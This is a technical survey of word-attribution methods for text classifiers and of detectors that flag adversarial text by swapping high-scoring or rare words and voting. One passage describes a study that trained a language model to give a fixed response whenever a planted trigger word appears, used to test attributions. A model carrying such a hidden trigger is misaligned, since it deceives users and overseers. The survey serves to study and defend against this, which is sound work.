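On e-SNLI, attention looks slightly better than the gradient for Llama-3.2 with deletion, but far worse with infill. Basu and Chakraborty count a win rate above 55% as positive evidence, and switching between deletion and infill moved the win rate across that threshold in 5 of the 28 cases with attention. Deletion usually gave the higher win rate on short texts. On IMDB, infill gave the higher win rate for most models, probably because the text left after deleting 80% of a long review barely resembles a review.

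With deletion, 18 of 56 win rates were below 50%, and 14 of those came from the gradient method, which often gave the highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence. But half of the 18 were between 45% and 50%, which means many of these attributions were close to random rather than clearly worse.

Basu and Chakraborty recommend using both edits and trusting a result more when they agree. This is sensible, but both edits produce unnatural text, so both results could be wrong in the same way. F-Fidelity instead fine-tunes the model on edited texts so that they are no longer unfamiliar to it. Basu and Chakraborty object that this tests a different model from the one in use.

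For Integrated Gradients, these results are a reason to ignore small differences on deletion tests, such as the sequential version's lead of less than three points over the ordinary one with the mask token. The mask token's lead over padding is much larger, and a test that removes no words also supports it.

### Tests with a known answer

In that test, tokens that Bastings and colleagues planted in the training data determine the label. The tokens were new to the classifier's vocabulary, and the texts containing them made the training set 20% larger.

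When a rule needed two tokens, they also added only one of them to some ordinary texts and left the labels unchanged. Otherwise the classifier might have learned to treat every text with a strange token as a special case.

The main measure is precision, the share of a rule's $k$ tokens that are among the $k$ highest-scoring tokens, averaged over all test texts. The table gives the results for each type of rule, averaged over two sets of film reviews and one set of comments labelled for toxicity. A "token in context" counts only if another token is also present.

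| Classifier and attribution | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, Integrated Gradients, zero embedding, logits | 100% | 78% | 86% |
| BERT, Integrated Gradients, mask token, logits | 80% | 57% | 60% |
| BERT, Integrated Gradients, mask token, probabilities | 52% | 41% | 44% |
| BERT, length of the plain gradient | 99% | 95% | 99% |

Integrated Gradients did better than a random order, which put at most 10% of the planted tokens at the top in the LSTM tests, so it does pick up information about these classifiers. But on BERT it missed a fifth of the single tokens even with its best settings. For a rule with two tokens, a precision near 50% can mean that the method ranks one token at the top and the other far down. On IMDB, a developer using Integrated Gradients would have had to read the top 110 tokens on average to find both tokens of a token-in-context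 rule. When tokens were ranked by the length of the plain gradient instead, the top two were usually enough.

Increasing the number of steps along the path from 100 to 1,000 made a clear difference only for tokens in context with probabilities, where precision on BERT rose from 33% to 41%. How each vector was reduced to one number mattered far more. On BERT, taking the mean of the plain gradient's entries, as *TextShield* does, identified only 42% of the planted tokens over all nine tests, compared with 98% when using the gradient's length.

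Part of the gap between Integrated Gradients and the gradient's length could come from the sign of the scores. Integrated Gradients gives a negative score to a token that counts against the predicted label, so that token ranks at the bottom however important it is. The gradient's length ignores sign and measures only size. Sign cannot explain why Integrated Gradients misses single tokens that determine the label, because such a token should support the label.

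Bastings and colleagues also repeated the tests with planted tokens that contradicted the original label, because the other words in a positive review might still influence a "positive" prediction even if the planted token is enough to produce it. They got very similar results.

The tests still cover only English texts, two labels and one training run per classifier. The planted tokens are also unusually reliable signals, and the classifiers learned them from scratch, whereas BERT was pretrained on ordinary words in varied contexts. It is hard to trust a method on subtler cues, such as a writer's style, if it misses these tokens, and even a method that finds them may do worse on such cues.

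A weaker kind of test checks whether the scores depend on what the model has learned. Sarpong and Commey describe an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, who replaced the weights of image classifiers with random values. Guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method, produced visually similar attributions before and after the change, so it revealed little about the trained classifiers.

The same check would be easy to run on a text classifier, but a partial resemblance between the scores before and after randomization would be hard to interpret. Integrated Gradients multiplies the average gradient by the distance between the word's embedding and the baseline. Randomizing only the later layers leaves this distance unchanged, so words far from the baseline may keep high scores. Passing the check would show only that the scores depend on the trained weights, not that they rank the words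 correctly.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

The planted tokens show that Integrated Gradients can do much better than chance on a particular classifier. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues limits only what the scores can guarantee for every model in a class. In symbols, let $H_0$ and $H_1$ be the sets of models whose output falls or rises, respectively, when a feature increases near the input, and let a decision rule $h$ answer 0 or 1 from the attributions $A(F)$. For complete and linear attributions,

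$$\min_{F \in H_0} P\big(h(A(F)) = 0\big) + \min_{F \in H_1} P\big(h(A(F)) = 1\big) \leq 1$$

where each minimum stands for the worst case over the set. A rule that always answers 1 already achieves a total of 1, so reading the scores brings no guaranteed improvement.

The theorem does not contradict completeness, because it covers only questions about a region around the input that excludes the baseline.

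*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) derives a related conflict from a much simpler model, whose output jumps from 0 to 1 when the first feature reaches zero. When that feature is well above zero, small changes have no effect on the output, so a purely local attribution would give every feature a score of zero. But if the feature's baseline is below zero, completeness requires the scores to add up to 1, so no method can satisfy both requirements.

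The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues needs models with only two linear pieces outside the region of interest. Models with one feature and at most two pieces in total already show the problem, since the same score can go with a rising or a falling output. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) misreads these conditions when it dismisses the theorem as unsurprising, saying it shows only that a linear explanation cannot capture a model with many linear pieces.

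A better reply is that trained classifiers may not resemble the worst case. The planted-token results support this when the question is which tokens determine the label. They do not show whether a word's score predicts the effect of replacing it with a synonym, and Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments on tabular and image data give little reason to expect that it does.

Another response is to ask narrower questions that attributions can answer. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) examine when a feature with a small average SHAP value is safe to drop. They construct a model that depends on a feature whose SHAP value is zero for every input in the data. This is possible because SHAP also evaluates the model on unlikely combinations of features, where the model's outputs can hide this dependence.

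The proposed remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing the average SHAP scores, which guarantees that a small average justifies dropping the feature. This guarantee covers averages over many inputs, so it does not extend to the Integrated Gradients scores of a single review. Shuffling columns would also turn reviews into random sequences of words.

A different impossibility result concerns models trained more than once. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Equally good models can rely on different features, so a ranking that is faithful to each model must change between models. The result applies naturally to text, where many words occur together, but it does not make the scores wrong for any single classifier.

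Small edits to a text can also change a single classifier's attributions considerably without changing the predicted label, so a changed explanation does not by itself mean the prediction changed.

### Agreement and validity in language models

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define faithfulness through two conditions. The first is agreement. For every edit in a chosen set, the change in the logit that the scores predict, $\hat{\Delta}$, must be close to the actual change $\Delta$:

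$$|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}| \leq \xi$$

Here $\xi$ is the largest acceptable error. The second condition, validity, requires that the model was trained to handle the edited texts. For example, masking a word is a valid edit only if the model was trained to handle masked words.

They argue that gradient methods fail the first condition because gradients measure the effect of tiny changes, while people care about removing whole words. This is too quick for Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients over the full distance from the baseline. Whether it meets the condition depends on the edit, as "not good" shows. The table gives the change in the logit for "positive", with removal of each word on its own as the alternative way to score words:

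| Words removed | Predicted by Integrated Gradients | Predicted by removing each word on its own | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | +1.5 | +3 | +3 |
| "good" | −0.5 | +1 | +1 |
| Both | +1 | +4 | +1 |

Integrated Gradients gives the exact change in the model's output when both words are removed, but the wrong change when either word is removed alone, and its score for "good" even has the wrong sign. Scores from removing one word at a time are exact for each single removal but wrong when both words are removed. When words interact, no single score per word can be right for all three edits, so anyone claiming that an attribution is faithful should state which edits the claim covers.

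Madsen and colleagues question the validity of perturbation-based methods because the usual replacements are out-of-distribution inputs. They propose training with masked words from the start, as they did with Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. A developer can do something similar for an existing classifier by masking random words during fine-tuning. This would make tests with masked words fairer, but it would not make single-word scores predict the effect of editing several words together. Madsen and colleagues also argue against Integrated Gradients without a measured comparison, and they present their own model as the alternative.

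*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method with Integrated Gradients and other rival methods, after tuning the rivals' settings. The comparison scores internal parts of language models, such as individual neurons, instead of words. The paper's method learns its scores through training. Each training step picks a random number $k$, keeps the $k$ highest-scoring parts mostly as they are, and pushes the others towards the values they would have for a different input. It then adjusts the scores to bring the output closer to the original answer.

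The method is closely related to Integrated Gradients. After one step of ordinary gradient descent, the learned scores equal, on average, those from a version of Integrated Gradients that weights some parts of the path more than others, shifted by a constant. Further training can correct rankings that work poorly. Arora and colleagues argue that the impossibility theorem does not apply to their method, because it learns an order instead of scores with a fixed sum. It also optimises directly for the question at hand, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommended.

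On a benchmark with four language models and twelve model-task combinations, the learned scores beat every other method tested, including Integrated Gradients, on the main measure. This was how much of the original output survives when only the top-ranked parts keep their values. Integrated Gradients was sometimes slightly ahead on a second measure, which gives more weight to very small selections. When training used small values of $k$ more often, the learned scores overtook Integrated Gradients on the second measure but did somewhat worse on the main one.

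This is good evidence that a learned ranking can improve on Integrated Gradients for a specified kind of edit. It is weaker evidence about faithfulness in general, because the method trains on nearly the same replacement procedure that the benchmark uses for scoring. The learned scores also describe a whole set of examples, so they do not replace an explanation of one text.

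## Comparison with methods that remove or replace words

Integrated Gradients needs the classifier's gradients and runs the classifier on mixtures of embeddings that don't correspond to any real text. Perturbation-based methods avoid both by removing or replacing words, running the classifier on the edited texts, and computing word scores from the changes in its output. The usual ones are leave-one-out, LIME and SHAP, which differ in how many words they remove at a time and how they combine the results.

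### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out removes one word, keeps the rest of the text and records the change in the output. If $v(S)$ is the output when only the words in the set $S$ are present, and $N$ is the set of all words, the score of word $i$ is

$$\phi_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

For "not good", leave-one-out gives the same scores as the sequential version of Integrated Gradients, −3 for "not" and −1 for "good". These scores add up to −4 instead of −1 because leave-one-out counts the words' joint effect of −3 twice, once for each word.

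Redundant words cause the opposite error. In "superb and moving", removing either adjective leaves the probability at 0.95, so both score 0, even though removing them together lowers it to 0.50.

### LIME

LIME removes several words at a time and fits a simple model to the results:

1. Pick random sets of words and remove them from the text, which gives many edited versions.
2. Run the classifier on each version.
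3. Give each version a weight that is larger the more it resembles the original text.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the output from which words are present, and use its coefficients as the scores.

Let $z_i$ be 1 if word $i$ is present in a version and 0 if it is missing, and let $\pi(z)$ be the version's weight. LIME then chooses the scores that minimize

$$\sum_z \pi(z) \Big( v(z) - \phi_0 - \sum_i \phi_i z_i \Big)^2$$

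usually with a penalty that keeps the scores small.

"Not good" has only four versions, so we can fit LIME's linear model to all of them instead of a sample. The logits are −1 for the full text, 2 for "good", 0 for "not" and 0 for the empty text. If each missing word halves a version's weight, the weights are 1, ½, ½ and ¼. Without a regularization penalty, "not" then scores −2 and "good" scores 0. With equal weights, the scores are −1.5 and 0.5. As the weight of the empty text shrinks towards zero, the scores approach the leave-one-out scores of −3 and −1. The user's choice of weights therefore determines whether "good" gets a positive, negative or zero score.

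### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. For a text, we start from the empty text and add the words in some order, keeping each at its original position. Each word gets the change in output that occurs when it arrives. Its Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \Big( v(\text{earlier words and } i) - v(\text{earlier words}) \Big)$$

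| Order | Change when "not" arrives | Change when "good" arrives | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not", then "good" | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| "good", then "not" | −3 | 2 | −1 |
| Average | −1.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

Shapley values always add up to the total change in output, because the changes from adding the words one at a time do so in every order. Redundant words also get nonzero scores. In "superb and moving", whichever adjective is added first raises the probability by 0.45 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 0.225.

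SHAP is a family of methods for estimating these values. KernelSHAP, the version for arbitrary models, uses the same kind of regression as LIME but with different weights. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, gives the weight of a version that keeps $k$ of $n$ words as

$$\pi(k) = \frac{n - 1}{\binom{n}{k}\, k\, (n - k)}$$

In a five-word text, a version with one or four words gets three times the weight of a version with two or three. The formula has no finite value for the empty and full texts, so the regression must match those two outputs exactly. For "not good", the regression again gives −1.5 and 0.5. Shapley sampling instead averages over randomly chosen orders.

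### When Integrated Gradients and Shapley values differ

Integrated Gradients also gives "not" −1.5 and "good" 0.5. The two methods agree whenever the output is a sum of products of on/off variables, each marking whether a word is present, because both split each product equally among its words. Real classifiers rarely have this form between the baseline and input embeddings, so the two methods can give different scores.

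Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the difference between Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the input (1, 3) and the baseline (0, 0). On the straight path from baseline to input, $x_1$ is never larger than $x_2$, so the output equals $x_1$. Integrated Gradients therefore gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0. Shapley values average over the orders in which the features can be changed from their baseline values to their input values. Changing the first feature leaves the output at 0, because the other is still 0, and changing the second raises it to 1. Each feature is second in half of the orders, so each scores ½.

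Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two answers "somewhat subjective". Integrated Gradients credits the input that limits the output, which makes sense to someone who wants to know which input to increase. But the output falls to 0 if either input does, so someone who wants to know what the output requires has no reason to treat the inputs differently.

The case for equal shares is stronger for words. Let $a$ and $b$ be 1 if two particular words are present and 0 if they are absent, and compare the models $\min(a, 3b)$ and $ab$. Both output 1 if the text contains both words and 0 otherwise, so they agree on every text. Yet Integrated Gradients gives scores of (1, 0) for $\min(a, 3b)$ and (½, ½) for $ab$. This does not violate implementation invariance, because the models differ at intermediate values such as $a = b = 0.5$. Shapley values are (½, ½) for both models because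 they depend only on outputs for actual texts.

Agreement between the methods does not prove that they are right, either. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored internal features of a language model with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and other methods, and compared the scores with the effects of changing those features directly. The methods' agreement with each other did not indicate how well their scores matched those effects.

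### Cost, access and unnatural inputs

A forward pass runs the classifier once, and a backward pass computes the gradients. For a text of 200 words, typical settings need the following numbers of passes:

| Method | Setting | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | – | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 50 steps | 50 | 50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 300 steps | 300 | 300 |
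| Leave-one-out | Every word once | 201 | 0 |
| LIME or KernelSHAP | 512 edited texts | 512 | 0 |
| Shapley sampling | 25 random orders | About 5,000 | 0 |
| Exact Shapley values | Every subset of words | About 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | 0 |

A backward pass takes roughly one to two times as much computation as a forward pass, so 50 steps of Integrated Gradients take about as much as 100 to 150 forward passes. Leave-one-out takes less computation when the text has fewer words than that. Running time also depends on the software. Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, timed 20 steps of Integrated Gradients against leave-one-out on AG News. Integrated Gradients took 54 milliseconds per text with an LSTM, and leave-one-out took 62. With a transformer, the type of network BERT belongs to, they took 58 and 26.

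LIME and KernelSHAP can use any number of edited texts, but too few make the scores unreliable. On ten short texts, Delaunay compared rankings from smaller samples with rankings from 1,024 edited versions. For a multiple-choice question, the rank correlation for KernelSHAP was 0.67 with 128 versions and 0.84 with 512. For LIME, it was 0.62 with 128 and 0.79 with 512. A 200-word text has many more scores to estimate, so it probably needs larger samples to reach the same agreement.

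| | Integrated Gradients | Leave-one-out | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Gradients | Outputs | Outputs | Outputs |
| Same scores on every run | Yes | Yes | Only with the same random sample | Only with the same random sample, unless exact |
| Scores add up to the change in output | Yes, with enough steps | No | No | Yes |
| Joint effect of two words | Split according to the path | Counted in full for each word | Depends on the weights | Split equally |
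| Unnatural inputs | Mixtures of embeddings | Texts with one gap | Texts with many gaps | Texts with many gaps |

The choice of method often depends on how much access the user has to the model. A company that offers a classifier through an online interface usually returns only labels or probabilities, which rules out Integrated Gradients but not the other three methods.

All four methods run the classifier on texts unlike its training data. Leave-one-out stays closest to the original text, while Shapley values require outputs for texts with almost no words left. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected in 2017 that such inputs could distort the scores.

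Results also depend on whether words are deleted or replaced with masks. Delaunay tested language models trained without mask tokens. On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, deleting the words that KernelSHAP ranked highest lowered the probability by 0.66 on average, compared with 0.20 for randomly chosen words. With masks instead of deletion, the drops were 0.58 and 0.30, respectively. The masks disrupted the model even where they replaced unimportant words, which made good and bad rankings harder to tell apart. BERT's general training included masks, so it may be less affected.

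### Measurements on text classifiers

*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) is an early broad comparison covering three tasks and three types of network. It averages five measures, each scaled from 0 to 1: overlap with words people had marked, how well the scores predict the classifier's confidence, the loss of performance when high-scoring words are masked, and two kinds of consistency. The study left out Integrated Gradients but included gradient × input, reduced to one number per token in two ways. The table shows some of the results. CNN stands for convolutional network, an older type that detects short patterns of words.

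| Classifier and task | Gradient × input, vector length | Gradient × input, mean | LIME | Shapley sampling | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, sentence pairs | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| BERT, film reviews | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| BERT, tweets | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| LSTM, film reviews | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| CNN, tweets | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.59 |

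Atanasova and colleagues concluded that gradient methods do best overall, although LIME came first in two of the nine combinations. LIME's worst result was on film reviews, which averaged 835 tokens, compared with about 20 for tweets. On the same reviews, it did much better with BERT than with the LSTM, so length alone cannot explain the result.

Their conclusion does not carry over to Integrated Gradients. The gradient methods did well when the researchers scored each token by the length of its vector. When they used the mean of the vector's components instead, gradient × input did worse than LIME in six of the nine combinations, including all three with BERT. Users of Integrated Gradients usually take the signed sum of the components, which ranks tokens in the same order as the mean.

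Later studies test Integrated Gradients directly. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, trained a language model with one billion parameters to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. They then measured how much of each method's total attribution fell on that word:

| Method | Share on the trigger word |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.67 |
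| LIME | 0.37 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.04 |

This is a poor result for Integrated Gradients, but the test suits leave-one-out unusually well. One word determines the response, and removing any other word changes little. The model also generates text rather than classifying it, and the path started from a blank-space token, a baseline with no track record on classifiers. In a second model, which responded to the trigger less reliably, no method put more than 8% of its attribution on the trigger word.

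The ranking was completely different on small networks that Lee and colleagues built by hand to compute "and" or "or" over ten inputs. Integrated Gradients matched the expected scores exactly, while Shapley sampling had an average squared error of 0.01 and KernelSHAP about 0.35. When they trained networks on the same tasks, Integrated Gradients and Shapley sampling performed almost equally well, with errors of 0.03 to 0.05.

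KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling estimate the same values, so the large gap between them must come mostly from how they approximate those values. KernelSHAP did very well in a similar test by Delaunay, where it used 512 edited versions of each text. Delaunay gave four language models a rule in their instructions, such as classifying a patient's note as urgent if it contains "velvet" or "cobalt". The table shows the share of these code words that each method ranked at the top when the model followed the rule.

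| Rule | Cases | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 22 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Either of two | 28 | 71% | 89% | 100% |
| Any of three | 28 | 64% | 57% | 100% |
| Both of two | 26 | 100% | 98% | 100% |

Leave-one-out failed on redundant code words for the same reason as on "superb and moving". KernelSHAP found all of them, but it splits the credit equally whether the model needs both words or only one, so its scores are the same for both rules. To tell the rules apart, Delaunay measured the joint effects of pairs of words. This identified the "either of two" rule in 82% of cases with probabilities and in all cases with log-odds, which saturate less.

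Delaunay did not test Integrated Gradients. Artificial code words are also easier to find than ordinary evidence. On natural sentence pairs, the ranking of the removal methods depended on the measure. KernelSHAP lowered the probability more than leave-one-out did (0.66 against 0.59), but leave-one-out agreed slightly more often with the words people marked (59% against 57%).

Guo and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients with removal methods on ten measures of faithfulness. On IMDB reviews, Integrated Gradients ranked better on average than leave-one-out when the classifier was an LSTM (3.3 against 4.6, where 1 is best) but worse when it was a transformer (5.6 against 3.6). On AG News, leave-one-out ranked better with both networks. But the AG News figures for Integrated Gradients are identical to those for the plain gradient on at least eight of the ten measures. This suggests a problem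 with the implementation, so the IMDB results are better evidence.

The figures for LIME and KernelSHAP in that study are not very informative, because both methods used only ten edited versions of each text, too few to determine a separate score for each word in a 200-word review. KernelSHAP still ranked first on IMDB with the LSTM when the test inserted high-scoring words into an empty text, but second to last when the test deleted them from the full text. The insertion test may not be a good test of faithfulness, since it ranked such a rough estimate above every other method.

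### Texts from another source

Classifiers often handle texts from a different source than their training data. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, trained BERT on each of six collections of reviews and tested explanations on two other collections each time. Comprehensiveness was often higher on the other collections. For a classifier trained on Yelp, for example, Integrated Gradients scored 0.16 on Yelp and 0.24 on IMDB.

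The rise is misleading, because the score of a random ranking of the words also rose, from 0.12 to 0.19. Over all collections, Integrated Gradients beat the random ranking by an average of only about 0.05 on familiar texts and 0.04 on unfamiliar ones, so its explanations were barely better than chance and the change of source made little difference to them. Attention weights multiplied by their gradients did clearly better on both kinds of text. Chrysostomou and Aletras used a zero baseline for Integrated Gradients, which also did poorly on BERT in the tests with planted tokens.

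*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023) used the same design and mostly found higher faithfulness on familiar texts, except on Yelp. The direction of the effect is therefore uncertain. Neither study included LIME or SHAP.

*Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models* (Firmawan and Darnoto) compares SHAP with attention weights on film reviews and on tweets labelled for hate speech. SHAP did better with all four models on both datasets. However, the test removes the top-scoring words, which favours SHAP because it also computes its scores by removing words. The two datasets also involve different tasks, so the comparison shows how SHAP performs on different kinds of text, but not what happens when a classifier is applied to texts it was not trained for.

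### Choosing a method

Leave-one-out is the best way to find out what would happen without a particular word. The answer is exact for the chosen kind of removal, and checking one word takes only two forward passes. Shapley values are safer when several words may carry the same evidence, provided the text is short enough or there is enough compute for stable estimates. LIME had no clear advantage over KernelSHAP in the recent tests with adequate samples, and its scores depend on a weighting that is hard to justify.

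Integrated Gradients is useful when a developer can access the model's gradients and wants to divide the whole change in output among the words of a long text. The developer should be able to justify the choice of baseline, because the scores are relative to it. If the developer only needs to rank the words, using the length of the plain gradient takes much less computation and found far more of the planted tokens on BERT.

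A developer can also combine the two approaches by using gradients to pick candidate words and removal to check them. Removing each of the ten highest-ranked words, and then every pair of them, shows which matter on their own and which matter only together. This takes 55 edited texts, about a quarter of the 200 that leave-one-out needs for a 200-word text.

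## Detecting adversarial text by replacing high-scoring words and voting

A defender can also detect attacks by replacing a few words in each incoming text with synonyms and flagging the text if the label changes. Most attacks stop as soon as they change the label, so the new label often has only a narrow margin and depends on the exact words the attacker chose. Replacing some of those words with other synonyms tends to restore the original label. In an ordinary review, several words usually support the label, so synonyms seldom change it.

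Three detectors use this idea. They differ mainly in which words they replace: rare words, random words, or words with high Integrated Gradients scores.

### Replacing rare words

Attackers who substitute synonyms tend to choose uncommon ones. In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) counted how often the original words and their substitutes occur in the classifier's training data. When PWWS attacked a RoBERTa classifier on IMDB, the average natural logarithm of the count was 6.9 for the original words and 4.4 for their substitutes, a twelvefold difference in frequency. Excluding substitutes that never occur in the training data still leaves a sevenfold difference.

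Their detector, frequency-guided word substitution (FGWS), replaces every word rarer than a threshold with its most frequent synonym or near neighbour in embedding space, provided that this word is more common. Let $X$ be the incoming text, $X'$ the rewritten text and $p_y$ the probability of the label $y$ that the classifier first gave. FGWS flags the text if

$$p_y(X) - p_y(X') > \gamma$$

In one example, PWWS replaced "smart" and "sweet" in a short film review with "impertinent" and "odoriferous", and the classifier's label changed from positive to negative with 56.3% confidence. FGWS happened to restore both original words, and the label returned to positive with 99.9% confidence.

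Mozes and colleagues chose $\gamma$ so that the detector flagged at most 10% of clean validation texts. Against four attacks on RoBERTa, it caught 76 to 92% of adversarial IMDB reviews and 57 to 75% of adversarial SST-2 texts. With thresholds aimed at false positive rates of 1% and 5%, it caught 34 to 90% on IMDB and 32 to 67% on SST-2.

An attacker could avoid rare words. In preliminary tests, Mozes and colleagues allowed only substitutes as frequent as the originals, and the attacks became much less effective because fewer words were available. But those attacks used synonyms, while BAE gets its substitutes from a language model, and these are often common words.

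### Replacing random words

Wang, Yifeng and He (2022), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples Through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, observe that an attacker picks each substitute word to work with the earlier ones, so changing a few words at random can break the combination. Their detector, randomized substitution and vote (RS&V), makes several variants of the text by replacing randomly chosen words with synonyms, adds up the variants' logits and takes the class with the highest total. It flags the text if this class differs from the original label. It needs no extra training or access to gradients.

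Random replacement also changes many words that the attacker never touched. *CHECKHARD* (Nguyen-Son, Ung, et al., 2022) makes this objection to earlier detectors that swap in synonyms. The problem matters most in short texts, where one badly chosen synonym can change a clean text's label.

### Replacing words with high attributions

The Explainability-Guided Vote (EGV), which Moraliyage and colleagues introduced in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence with Integrated Gradients for the Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, uses attributions to choose the words:

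1. Classify the text and compute Integrated Gradients scores for the predicted label.
2. Select the $k$ words with the strongest positive and negative scores.
3. Build several variants of the text by replacing selected words with synonyms.
4. Classify the variants and let them vote on a label.
5. Flag the text if the vote differs from the first label.

Suppose a classifier adds up one number per word and labels a text positive if the total is above zero. If the baseline contributes nothing, each word's Integrated Gradients score for "positive" is exactly its number. A review calls the plot "clumsy" (−2.0), the acting "dull" (−1.5) and the music "pleasant" (1.0). The total is −2.5, so the label is negative. An attacker replaces "clumsy" with "gauche" (1.4) and "dull" with "muted" (−0.3), which raises the total to 2.1 and changes the label to positive.

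The strongest positive score now belongs to "gauche" and the strongest negative score to "muted". Three variants that replace both words might give:

| Replacement for "gauche" | Replacement for "muted" | Total with "pleasant" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "awkward" (−1.6) | "dull" (−1.5) | −2.1 | Negative |
| "graceless" (−1.2) | "quiet" (0.3) | 0.1 | Positive |
| "clumsy" (−2.0) | "subdued" (−0.2) | −1.2 | Negative |

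The vote is two to one for "negative", and the sum of the totals is also negative. The first label was positive, so the detector flags the review. In a clean review with "charming" (1.8), "witty" (1.5) and "thin" (−0.6), the detector would replace "charming" and "thin". Even if it swapped in "lovely" (1.4) and "flimsy" (−1.4), the total would be 1.5 and the label would stay positive.

The method can fail if the attacker picks a word that doesn't affect the classifier's output. Suppose the attacker had replaced "clumsy" with "inelegant" (0) instead of "gauche". The total would be 0.7, still positive, but "pleasant", which the attacker didn't change, would have the highest positive score. The detector would replace "pleasant" and "muted" but keep "inelegant". If the replacements were "nice" (0.9) and "subdued", for example, the total would still be 0.7. FGWS could detect this attack if "inelegant"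 is rare enough, because replacing it with "awkward" lowers the total to −0.9.

### Results on three datasets

Moraliyage and colleagues tested the method on IMDB, SST-2 and AG News with three victim classifiers: a word-level CNN, a Bi-LSTM (an LSTM that reads the text in both directions) and BERT. They attacked the classifiers with PWWS, TextFooler, BAE and DeepWordBug. The table gives accuracy and F1 for BERT. It omits DeepWordBug, for which the paper reports no results from the rival methods.

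| Dataset and attack | EGV | RS&V | FGWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, PWWS | 85.2% / 0.86 | 86.2% / 0.84 | 90.0% / 0.86 |
| IMDB, TextFooler | 88.8% / 0.90 | 90.6% / 0.90 | 87.5% / 0.82 |
| IMDB, BAE | 73.2% / 0.68 | 73.6% / 0.65 | 73.7% / 0.57 |
| SST-2, PWWS | 64.5% / 0.63 | 65.5% / 0.50 | 84.5% / 0.83 |
| SST-2, TextFooler | 67.5% / 0.67 | 69.4% / 0.58 | 75.9% / 0.70 |
| SST-2, BAE | 61.9% / 0.59 | 58.4% / 0.33 | 59.9% / 0.41 |
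| AG News, PWWS | 84.4% / 0.87 | 83.0% / 0.80 | 88.4% / 0.87 |
| AG News, TextFooler | 87.6% / 0.89 | 83.0% / 0.80 | 82.5% / 0.78 |
| AG News, BAE | 65.0% / 0.67 | 68.5% / 0.58 | 51.2% / 0.24 |

Across all three classifiers, EGV had the highest F1 in 19 of 27 comparisons, tied for first in four, and lost in the other four. It had the highest accuracy in only nine of the 27, and in none of the nine on IMDB.

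A likely reason is that EGV flags more texts, including clean ones. F1 does not count the clean texts that a detector correctly lets through, so a detector that flags too much can still get a high F1. If half of the test texts are adversarial, a detector that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.67. EGV did no better than that on SST-2 with BERT against any of these three attacks.

With equal numbers of adversarial and clean texts, we can calculate recall and the false positive rate from accuracy and F1. On AG News with BERT and TextFooler, EGV would have caught at least 95% of the adversarial texts but flagged 20 to 25% of the clean ones. RS&V would have caught 66 to 70% and flagged at most 4%. Someone who checks flagged texts by hand might well prefer RS&V, despite its lower F1. On SST-2 with PWWS, FGWS would have caught about 76% of the adversarial texts and flagged 7% of the clean ones, while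 EGV would have caught 60% and flagged 31%.

These estimates are tentative because the published figures do not all fit one mix of texts. If $A$ is a detector's accuracy, the share of all texts that are correctly flagged adversarial examples is

$$\mathrm{TP} = \frac{F_1\,(1 - A)}{2\,(1 - F_1)}$$

For the CNN on AG News with PWWS, EGV has an accuracy of 91.1% and an F1 of 0.94. Together, these imply that correctly detected adversarial texts made up about 70% of all the texts. Allowing for rounding, at least 64% of the texts must have been adversarial. In the same comparison, RS&V has an accuracy of 92.2% and an F1 of 0.92, which is possible only if at most 56% were adversarial.

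Either the two detectors were tested on different mixes of adversarial and original texts, or the accuracy column does not show detection accuracy. If the mixes differed, the F1 scores are not comparable, because F1 rises with the share of adversarial texts. In the rows without a defence, the accuracy column shows how often the victim classifier labels attacked texts correctly, such as 0% for BERT on IMDB after TextFooler. In the other rows, it might show the classifier's accuracy after the defence has corrected some labels. That would remove the contradiction, but the estimates of recall and false positives would no longer hold.

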